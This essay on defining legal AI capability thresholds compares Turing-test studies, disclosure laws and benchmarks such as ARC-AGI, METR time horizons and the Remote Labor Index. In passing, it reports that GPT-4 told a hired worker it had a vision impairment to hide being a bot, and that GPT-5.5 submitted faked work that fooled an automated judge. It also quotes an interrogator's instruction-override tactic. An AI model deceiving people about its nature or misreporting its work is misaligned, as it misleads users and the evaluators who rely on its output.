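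Critics also objected that the organisers had treated Turing's forecast as a criterion, that five minutes shared between two conversations left very little time for either, and that two-thirds of the judges had been right. The organisers could reply that they had let judges raise any subject and that their test met the only threshold in Turing's paper. Both sides had a point, because Eugene Goostman did what Turing had predicted, fourteen years late, but hardly anyone concluded that it could think or do much else. The problem was the threshold. The same program had fallen just short of it in 2012, when it fooled 29 per cent of judges, and nobody could seriously argue that it had become intelligent in the meantime.

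A drafter can avoid part of this dispute by stating which characters the machine may adopt. A rule that it must pose as an adult native speaker of the test's language would have excluded Eugene Goostman's persona, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which was the best excuse for the program's errors.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Many early tests of large language models used a simpler game in which the judge talks to a single witness and decides whether it is a person. Wellyanto and colleagues describe one in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats. Players were right in 68 per cent of games overall, but in only 60 per cent of those with a chatbot. In another test, judges took GPT-4 for a person 49.7 per cent of the time, which was below the 66 per cent of the time that they recognised real people as human. A score from this game therefore means little without the corresponding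 score for humans.

Jones and Bergen went back to three players. The judge, called the interrogator, saw a split screen with a person on one side and an AI system on the other, and knew that exactly one was human. The conversations consisted of text messages of up to 300 characters and lasted at most five minutes, after which the interrogator had to choose which was the human. The system's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chose it, so a system that nobody can tell from a person should score about 50 per cent.

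The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness, and did not learn during the rounds whether their guesses were right. The analysis covers 1,023 games, which had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

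The researchers gave GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B two kinds of instructions. The shorter version told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied some background, such as recent news. The longer version also told the model to adopt the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers chose this persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models.

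A win rate of 50 per cent could also mean that the interrogators were not trying and had guessed at random. To rule this out, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s. Random guessing would have given ELIZA about 50 per cent as well. It scored 23 per cent, so the interrogators could spot a weak machine.

With the persona, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time, and LLaMa 56 per cent. Without it, the rates were 36 and 38 per cent. GPT-4o, tested only without a persona, was chosen 21 per cent of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA. Jones and Bergen explain GPT-4.5's lead over real people by saying that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, and that a machine can fit this idea better than many people do.

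The students were harder to fool than the online participants. GPT-4.5 with the persona won 69 per cent of its games against students and 76 per cent against online participants, while LLaMa won 45 and 65 per cent. The students may have had an advantage because they attended the same university as their human witnesses and could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. They also asked more logic and mathematics questions. But they did better than the online group with almost every line of questioning, so their choice of questions can't fully explain the difference.

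Turing's specimen questions were about poetry, arithmetic and chess, but most of these interrogators just chatted. In 61 per cent of games they made small talk about the witness's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation. The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre or tried to override a chatbot's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore everything it had been told. Few tried either, and Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these tactics worked or whether skilled interrogators happened to use them.

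For the version published in May 2026, Jones and Bergen added a test fixed at 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. In 396 games with 205 online participants, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

The most demanding well-known rules come from a 2002 bet between the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kapor bet that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 going to a charity of the winner's choice. Because "pass" could be interpreted in many ways, they wrote out a procedure.

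Three judges each interview four candidates, the computer and three human foils, for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in total. Each judge then says whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and ranks all four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two foils.

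If the judges give the computer ranks of 3, 2 and 3, where 4 is the most human, its median rank is 3. It meets the ranking condition if the foils' medians are 4, 2 and 1, because it has beaten two of them. This condition protects against generous judges, since a judge who calls every candidate human helps the computer meet the first requirement but still has to rank it against the foils.

Kurzweil and Kapor's test is long and thorough, but its rules exclude weak machines more reliably than they pass strong ones. If judges could not tell the computer from the foils at all, they would rank them at random, and the computer would meet the ranking condition only slightly more than half the time in a single session.

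Nobody appears to have held a session under these rules yet. In 2026, Jones and Bergen still listed tests of an hour or more as future work. The idea of a long Turing test has spread beyond the bet, and a popular forecasting question about general AI includes one among its four criteria.

### Four pass marks, one set of results

The table compares Jones and Bergen's results with four pass marks. "Indistinguishable" means the win rate was not significantly below 50 per cent, so chance could plausibly explain any shortfall. "Better than human" means the win rate was significantly above 50 per cent.

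| Pass mark | Met | Missed | Met or missed depending on the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of judges wrong (Turing's forecast) | GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and LLaMa with persona | ELIZA, GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 and LLaMa without persona: met with online judges, missed with students |
| Indistinguishable at 50% | GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and LLaMa with persona | ELIZA, GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 and LLaMa without persona: met with online judges, missed with students |
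| Better than human | GPT-4.5 with persona; GPT-5 only just | ELIZA, GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 and LLaMa without persona | LLaMa with persona: met with online judges in five-minute games, missed with students |
| Kurzweil–Kapor | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Results can depend heavily on who the judges are. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 42 per cent of its games against online judges and 28 per cent against students. Under a rule based on Turing's forecast, a company defending its product would want students as judges, while a regulator trying to bring the product within the rule would prefer the online group, and both could truthfully say they had run a standard three-party test.

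ELIZA, a 1960s program with no useful abilities, came close to the lowest pass mark of 30 per cent. Online judges took it for a human 27 per cent of the time, some because it seemed sarcastic or rude and they expected an AI to be more polite. A legal threshold set at 30 per cent would therefore produce many false triggers.

A system meets the middle standard when the evidence fails to show a difference, so a test with few games is easier to pass than one with many. This is why ELIZA matters so much in the design, and a legal test using this standard would have to specify the number of games.

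### Longer chats and better judges

Five minutes gives a judge little time to expose an impostor, and the 15-minute games only partly answer that objection. Judges in the longer games exchanged nearly three times as many messages and still couldn't reliably pick out the person. But LLaMa, which used the same persona and faced judges from the same website at both lengths, won 65 per cent of the short games and 56 per cent of the long ones. ELIZA's win rate fell from 27 per cent to 17 per cent. Both drops could be due to chance, but they suggest that more time helps the judge a little.

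In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report 36 longer games, played in Finnish, that took between 30 and 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday Finnish differs considerably from the written language. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on language did worst, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human and the model wrote it well.

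Although these games were long, each judge asked only about five questions on average, and each participant judged one conversation while answering questions in another. With only 36 games, the result is also compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time in a larger study. It is good evidence that the earlier results were not limited to English, but weaker evidence about what a determined questioner could find out in two hours.

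Another complaint is that the judges are untrained. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy. The largest recent study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), got somewhat different results in 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges on six tasks, ranging from captioning pictures to conversation. In most of the tasks, judges saw finished answers and could not ask questions. According to a preprint of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, judges who read finished conversations recognised machines as machines only 47 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues also recruited 33 AI experts, who were better than other people at spotting AI answers but no better at recognising human ones. Telling judges after each practice trial whether they had been right hardly helped.

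When judges asked the questions themselves, in a live three-party game against GPT-3.5, they were right every time. They made some mistakes against a LLaMa model with its safeguards switched off, but became more accurate as the conversation went on. Both models are old, so the perfect score doesn't show how well judges would do against current systems. But the contrast between reading transcripts and asking questions supports Turing's decision to have an interrogator, and is a reason not to replace live questioning with transcripts to save money.

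Software can detect differences between people and machines that human judges miss. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games and asked which conversation in each pair was between two humans. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 76 per cent, while the original human judges had been right in 55 per cent of these games. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, reached 89 per cent. "Indistinguishable" therefore meant only that these particular judges could not find the differences in the transcripts.

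The persona also made the AI judges less accurate. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 96 per cent on models without the persona to 59 per cent on models with it, and GPT-5.5's fell from 93 to 58 per cent. The persona did not affect GPTZero, but GPTZero was only 59 per cent accurate on ELIZA, which both language models identified every time. The best judges were newer than the models they judged and may have seen such models' writing in training, so they might do worse against models as new as themselves.

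Another study suggests that chatbots can be poor judges. Agarwal (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* that seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. The judges in Hager and colleagues' benchmark knew that one conversation in each pair involved a machine and only had to decide which one. A judge without that knowledge can accept everyone as human, which might explain some of the difference.

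Whether lay judges are good enough depends on what the test is for. They are the right judges if the worry is that machines will deceive ordinary people, and a detector's 89 per cent result is then irrelevant. A test meant to reveal what a system can do should use judges who know where to probe. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

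### Coached personas

Both models in Jones and Bergen's main study needed the persona to fool the students. A sceptic can say that the researchers passed the test rather than the model, because they worked out what a convincing human looks like and told it to act that way. Bergen partly agrees. He says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so.

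Jones and Bergen reply that every program, including ELIZA, needs instructions of some kind, and that a developer could train the same behaviour into a model instead of prompting it. They also argue that superficial tricks can't explain the result, because in a three-party game the machine has to seem more human than a real person. But the human witnesses had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen concede that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if asked to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

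Segersven and Henttonen offer the best answer to Bergen's doubt. Instead of writing a persona, they gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write instructions that would let a language model play the imitator well. They used those instructions throughout, adding only a rule that the model's answers should be about as long as the human's. The judges did no better than chance. So at least one newer model can work out for itself how to seem human if someone asks it to think about the problem first.

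For a legal test, specifying the coaching matters more than objecting to it. The same model can score 36 or 73 per cent depending on a few paragraphs of text that anyone can add after the test. Testers should use the most effective persona they can find if the rule concerns what a system can do, and the product's own instructions if it concerns a product on sale.

### Imitation and intelligence

The most important objection to using the game as a capability threshold is that it rewards deception. Cameron Jones calls it "a game about lying for the models" in UC San Diego's article, and Bergen says it increasingly measures humanlikeness. To pass, a very capable system has to hide much of its ability, because answering every question correctly would reveal that it is a machine. In Jones and Bergen's games, some of the most reliable verdicts came from judges who picked a witness as the human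 because it did not know something.

Zhang and colleagues found little relation between how well systems imitated people and how well they did on conventional measures. One captioning model described pictures more accurately than another but was easier to recognise as a machine. Critics of the test have concluded more broadly that imitation is the wrong goal. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an August 2026 article in *Science* argued against judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human.

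Jones and Bergen regard their test as one kind of evidence among several, to be used alongside fixed benchmarks, and do not claim that it settles whether a system is intelligent. Although a live questioner has advantages over a fixed benchmark, the win rate is not a good measure of general capability, because interrogators spent most of their time on small talk instead of finding out what the system could do.

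Some of the chatbots in Zhang and colleagues' live games revealed themselves by apologising that they were AI programs and could not answer. A developer who wanted to stay below a legal threshold based on imitation would only have to train its model to say it was an AI whenever a user asked. The model would then fall outside the law, though it could still write software or plan a fraud as well as before.

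### Duties to disclose that one is a machine

Imitation is a much better basis for laws about deception, where the concern is that a machine will be mistaken for a person. Agrawal recalls a 2023 safety evaluation in which GPT-4 hired a worker to help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. Wellyanto and colleagues have since built a system that imitates one of them, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with the system and the real person simultaneously, and identified the real one in 13 of 20 rounds, a result that guessing could easily produce.

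Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn, by the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply to some systems used in law enforcement, or where it is obvious in the circumstances to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with an AI. A company that breaches the duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

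California has two narrower rules. A 2018 statute, SB 1001, makes it unlawful to use a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Clear disclosure removes the liability. SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs. If a reasonable person would be misled into believing the chatbot is human, the operator must give clear notice that it is not. The operator must always tell users it knows to be minors, and remind them at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. People harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

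The condition in SB 243 is close to a Turing test written into law, and the exception in Article 50 raises a similar question. Neither law specifies an experiment, but either side in a dispute could run one. Jones and Bergen's judges knew that one of their two witnesses was a machine and were trying to find it. If people in that position pick the chatbot as the human 73 per cent of the time, a company can hardly claim that the chatbot is obviously a machine to a user who suspects nothing. A low score would be weaker evidence for the company, because unsuspecting users may miss what a suspicious judge would catch.

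A low pass mark also makes sense for a disclosure law. An unnecessary notice adds a line of text, while a missing one may leave someone confiding in, or sending money to, a person who does not exist. Turing's 30 per cent would be a defensible threshold for requiring the notice, though it is far too lenient as evidence of intelligence. A chatbot can easily fail the test by admitting it is a machine, but this does no harm under such a law because the admission gives the user the information the law requires.

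## Choosing what the test asks a system to do

The Turing test sets a single open-ended task, and in recent experiments most judges used it for small talk. A drafter who wants to measure capability more directly can use a fixed battery of existing tests, a profile of the abilities psychologists measure in people, puzzles that are new to the system, or work somebody would pay for. The choice can decide the result. Between July and September 2026, the best published scores were 15.8 per cent on a set of freelance projects and 99.9 per cent on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games.

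### A fixed battery

The best-known fixed battery comes from a forecasting site, Metaculus. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked its users when somebody would devise, test and publicly announce a system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner contest's $25,000 prize;
- score at least 90 per cent on a hard set of Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big";
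- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

A single system has to do all four, with no partial credit. It must also be unified enough to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for example, or to report its progress during the game. This rules out four specialist programs behind one interface.

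Different systems have reportedly met most of the criteria. Google's ST-MoE model scored 96 per cent on a large set of Winograd schemas in 2022, after training on questions of that type. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, around the 89th percentile. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 did well in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, although those lasted only 5 or 15 minutes. The Atari criterion is more doubtful. Go-Explore, which Uber's researchers built for games of this kind, cleared the first level in 2018 but needed far more than 100 hours of simulated play.

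Nobody appears to have put one system through the whole battery. In July 2026 Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was still open, with a median forecast of 3 September 2027. That is surprisingly late, given that AI systems had passed most parts of the test by 2025. The date probably reflects, in part, some forecasters' doubts that anyone will bother to run the whole test.

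The wording has also aged badly. The Loebner contest has ended, so nobody can ask its organisers what would have won. The limit on SAT papers is a worse problem, because companies train current models on much of the public web, which surely contains more than ten SAT papers. Read literally, the limit disqualifies all these models, however good they are at mathematics. If a statute included that clause, its threshold would not be triggered by any leading system, even one that should trigger it.

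A pass would not show much either. The author chose four skills that looked hard in 2020, and a system could have all of them without being able to keep a company's accounts or plan a cyberattack.

### A profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* bases its test on human abilities rather than on tasks that are difficult for machines. It counts a system as AGI if it matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to go together in the same person. Most major intelligence tests now follow this classification. The paper scores systems on ten of the theory's broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points.

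| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flight and date constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Recall and reorder a list | 2 | 4 |
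| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot what is odd in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text or react to a signal quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, the *A Definition of AGI* website still showed only these two models, though newer models had long since surpassed both. The best current models would presumably score much higher, but a regulator could not look up their scores.

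The paper specifies tasks but leaves the choice of questions to graders, who can use the best tests available at the time and mark the answers by hand. This should help the definition last, because graders can replace questions that models have memorised. But two graders acting in good faith can reach different totals, and the paper allows for people issuing their own estimates. A regulator would have to fix the questions and appoint the graders before each round.

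*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes criteria for judging claims about AGI, credits the definition with taking its ten abilities from an existing theory, so a developer cannot quietly drop the abilities its system lacks. But the paper faults the definition for not stating whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted.

Such gaps can matter a lot in tests of memory. *A Definition of AGI* describes long inputs and search tools as "capability contortions", workarounds that hide a missing ability. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name can keep notes during long coding sessions and search its earlier work. A psychologist may say that a model that looks up yesterday's instructions in its own notes doesn't have long-term memory. For most legal purposes, it should count as having long-term memory if the notes work, because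 the effect on other people is the same. A drafter who adopts this profile should state which tools the system may use.

A high total would show that a system has roughly the mental range of an educated adult, but not that it is dangerous or economically important. The paper defines "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately and says that some such systems could arrive before AGI.

### Averages and minimum scores

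Averaging scores across ten abilities lets a strength in one make up for a weakness in another. Suppose system A scores 100 per cent in nine abilities and 0 in long-term memory storage, while system B scores 90 per cent in all ten. Both average 90 per cent, so both would count as general if the pass mark were an average of 80 per cent. Yet system B is close to an educated adult in every ability, while system A needs its job explained again every day. If the rule also required at least 60 per cent in each ability, only system B would pass.

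*A Definition of AGI* gives a very similar example and recommends publishing the full profile alongside the total. The profile helps researchers, but a legal trigger requires a yes-or-no result.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for something between the two rules. It uses the generalised mean, which for scores s₁ to sₙ is

((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and as p approaches minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-5 drops from 58 to 24 per cent and GPT-4 from 27 to 7. (The 58 reflects a small difference from the published total of 57.)

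The method's result depends on how it handles zeros. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero whenever any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with 10⁻⁶. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. With a floor of 1 per cent, the same scores would give about 39 per cent. GPT-5's performance doesn't show which floor is right, and a company that had just missed a legal threshold would ask a court to consider the other one. Using the lowest score instead is cruder but easier to defend.

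Requiring a minimum score in every ability adds a chance of measurement error with each test. If a system is above the minimum in all ten abilities, and each test has a 95 per cent chance of confirming it, the system passes all ten only 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent. A developer could also stay outside the law by making its system fail a single test. The law would also miss a dangerous system that lacks one ability, such as one that can break into a power grid but cannot hear.

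Whether to use an average or a minimum therefore depends on what the law is for. A contract that depends on whether a system can replace a human employee needs minimums, because a system without memory could not do so. A safety law should set minimums only for abilities required to cause the harm it aims to prevent. Those would probably include reasoning and planning, but would not include keeping a musical beat.

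### Unfamiliar puzzles

The computer scientist François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills. The ARC-AGI tests apply this idea using puzzles that require almost no language or factual knowledge.

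Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 (Chollet, 2019) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The system must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles and more attention to what each answer costs. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the system must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people, so a program cannot do well by trying everything.

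The foundation brought out new versions because models had caught up with the old ones. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98.5 per cent on the first version and 95.0 per cent on the second. The second was almost saturated when the third appeared in March 2026, according to ddxgz's personal blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. That spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. The models often identified the effect of a single action but inferred the game's rules incorrectly. In September Astra scored 99.9 per cent, so the third version had separated people from machines for about six months.

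That score depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. In the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7 per cent. The other also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5 per cent with the standard harness and 98.0 per cent with the other.

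ARC Prize now publishes both figures. The standard harness allows fairer comparisons between companies. But if a legal trigger depends on what a system can do, the higher figure is the relevant one, because customers get the features that produced it.

The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 and covered only some of the 135 games, so Astra cost at least $139 per game. The human testers, about 500 members of the public, were paid roughly $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed. Astra was still the more efficient learner by the test's measure. In one run it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, even though that median left out people who never finished the level.

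OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that he believed the company had reached AGI, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize, which makes the test, disagrees. It had warned from the start that a top score would not prove AGI, and it points out that the games are fully predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of life. A high score shows that a system can quickly learn the rules of a small closed world. This is useful to know because it is hard to fake by memorising, but legislatures are not worried about puzzle games themselves.

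### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, expresses capability as a length of time. This is useful to legal drafters because a judge can understand "tasks that take an expert a week" more easily than "1,866 points". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation.

METR first collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses expert estimates. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time t:

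success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

Here h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, called the 50 per cent time horizon, and b describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For an agent with h = 120 minutes and b = 0.6, the curve predicts a success rate of 23 per cent on eight-hour tasks and 80 per cent on tasks of about 24 minutes, which is the agent's 80 per cent horizon. A statute could accurately describe this agent as a two-hour system or a 24-minute one, depending on which success rate it used.

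*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that leading models such as Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. METR's earlier tasks could not have measured this ability. From May 2026, METR warned on its website that results above 16 hours were unreliable because too few tasks were hard enough.

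The figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) that added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Models did worse on the judgement tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

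A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them much faster. A system's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of around that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an employee who knows the code would often be quicker. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

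The time horizon is also less precise than a figure in hours suggests. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but hardly change the doubling time.

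For a legal threshold of 16 hours, that error would put the true figure anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 amounts to a little over four months of progress. The error is therefore acceptable to a regulator who can tolerate being four months early or late, but probably not to a company in a lawsuit about one particular model.

The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

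### Paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) presents an OpenAI benchmark that extends beyond software engineering to 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which include preparing a quote for a customer of a medical equipment company. Experts compare the AI system's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

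By February 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had won 60 per cent of comparisons and tied 14 per cent (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*). Newer models have appeared since, but the ranking that covers them, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, compares models only with one another. Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with 1,866 points, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1,857. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a nine-point lead means winning about 51 per cent of the time. A regulator could use this ranking to find the leading models, but not to tell whether any of them works as well as an accountant.

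Brand and Burnham note that each GDPval task includes everything the worker needs and allows no questions. In their jobs, office workers have to find out what the client wants, search old files and respond to feedback. Brand and Burnham conclude that a top score would mean people delegate more of their tasks to AI, much as programmers already do, and not that AI could take over whole jobs.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI systems on projects that clients paid freelancers to do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the 240 projects span 23 freelance fields and represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. They include redesigning an engagement ring, animating an advertisement for a tree-care company and drawing floor plans. Human evaluators compare the AI system's files with the freelancer's and decide whether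 a reasonable client would accept the system's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, nearly twice that of the next model. Part of the rise came from a better set-up, with up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the first one's work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more per word. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), reports that US export controls interrupted the run after 218 projects.

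The index is expensive because people have to mark the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on older models. When tested on GPT-5.5, which had not been used in the adjustment, the judge gave an automation rate of 17.9 per cent, while human evaluators found 6.3 per cent. One reason was that GPT-5.5 had sometimes faked its work. For a bathroom redesign, it submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, and an evaluator would have had to open the 3D file to see that the actual design was a shapeless block. The AI judge did rank the systems in nearly the right order, so a regulator might use one to decide which systems people should evaluate, but not to decide whether a system exceeds the legal threshold.

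### A million dollars

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a test in a 2023 essay, *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*. The system would have a few months to turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform. It would have to study the market, design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate, advertise and sell. People would step in only where the law requires it, for instance to open a bank account.

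No published attempt appears to have followed these terms. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs ran a far smaller trial in which Claude managed a shop in Anthropic's office. The shop lost money, partly because Claude gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. A later round with newer models went better.

Suleyman's test is attractive because its score needs no interpretation and because it covers acting in the world over months, which the other formats barely test. But it has serious faults as a legal threshold. Profit depends on luck and the state of the market, and each attempt puts $100,000 at risk, so a regulator would struggle to repeat the test often enough to average out the luck. A system could also pass by selling counterfeit goods. If many companies entered similar systems, the systems would compete with one another and fewer would pass, even though none had become less capable.

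Money is a poor measure of generality. *A Definition of AGI* criticises a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that tied AGI to $100 billion in profit, because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Suleyman's version is better, since the system has to earn the money itself. But it would also mean letting an agent of unknown ability spend money and make deals with strangers before the test has shown whether that is safe.

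### Whether a test measures what its name says

In February 2026 three benchmarks were presented as measures of economically valuable work. Brand and Burnham list top scores of 74 per cent on GDPval, 30 per cent on APEX-Agents (which covers banking, consulting and corporate law) and 4 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. A law that required safeguards once AI "can perform half of economically valuable work" would have applied under GDPval but not under the other two.

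Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test's scores reflect the quality, or construct, that it is supposed to measure, such as intelligence or the ability to do office work. All three benchmarks can be accurate about their own tasks, but none of them measures work in general. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, which language models are good at. The Remote Labor Index leans towards video, design and 3D models, because its makers picked projects that a person can judge by looking or listening.

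For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Roughly half aimed to measure an abstract quality, such as reasoning, without a clear or agreed definition of it. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The review also warns of tests that accidentally measure a second skill. If a logic puzzle requires an answer in an awkward format, a model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong looks worse at logic than it is.

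Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 look like a case of this. The model scored 98 per cent once the software preserved its reasoning, so it could evidently play the games. The 17.5 per cent it scored without that feature mostly reflected how well it kept notes, which made the score a poor measure of its ability to learn.

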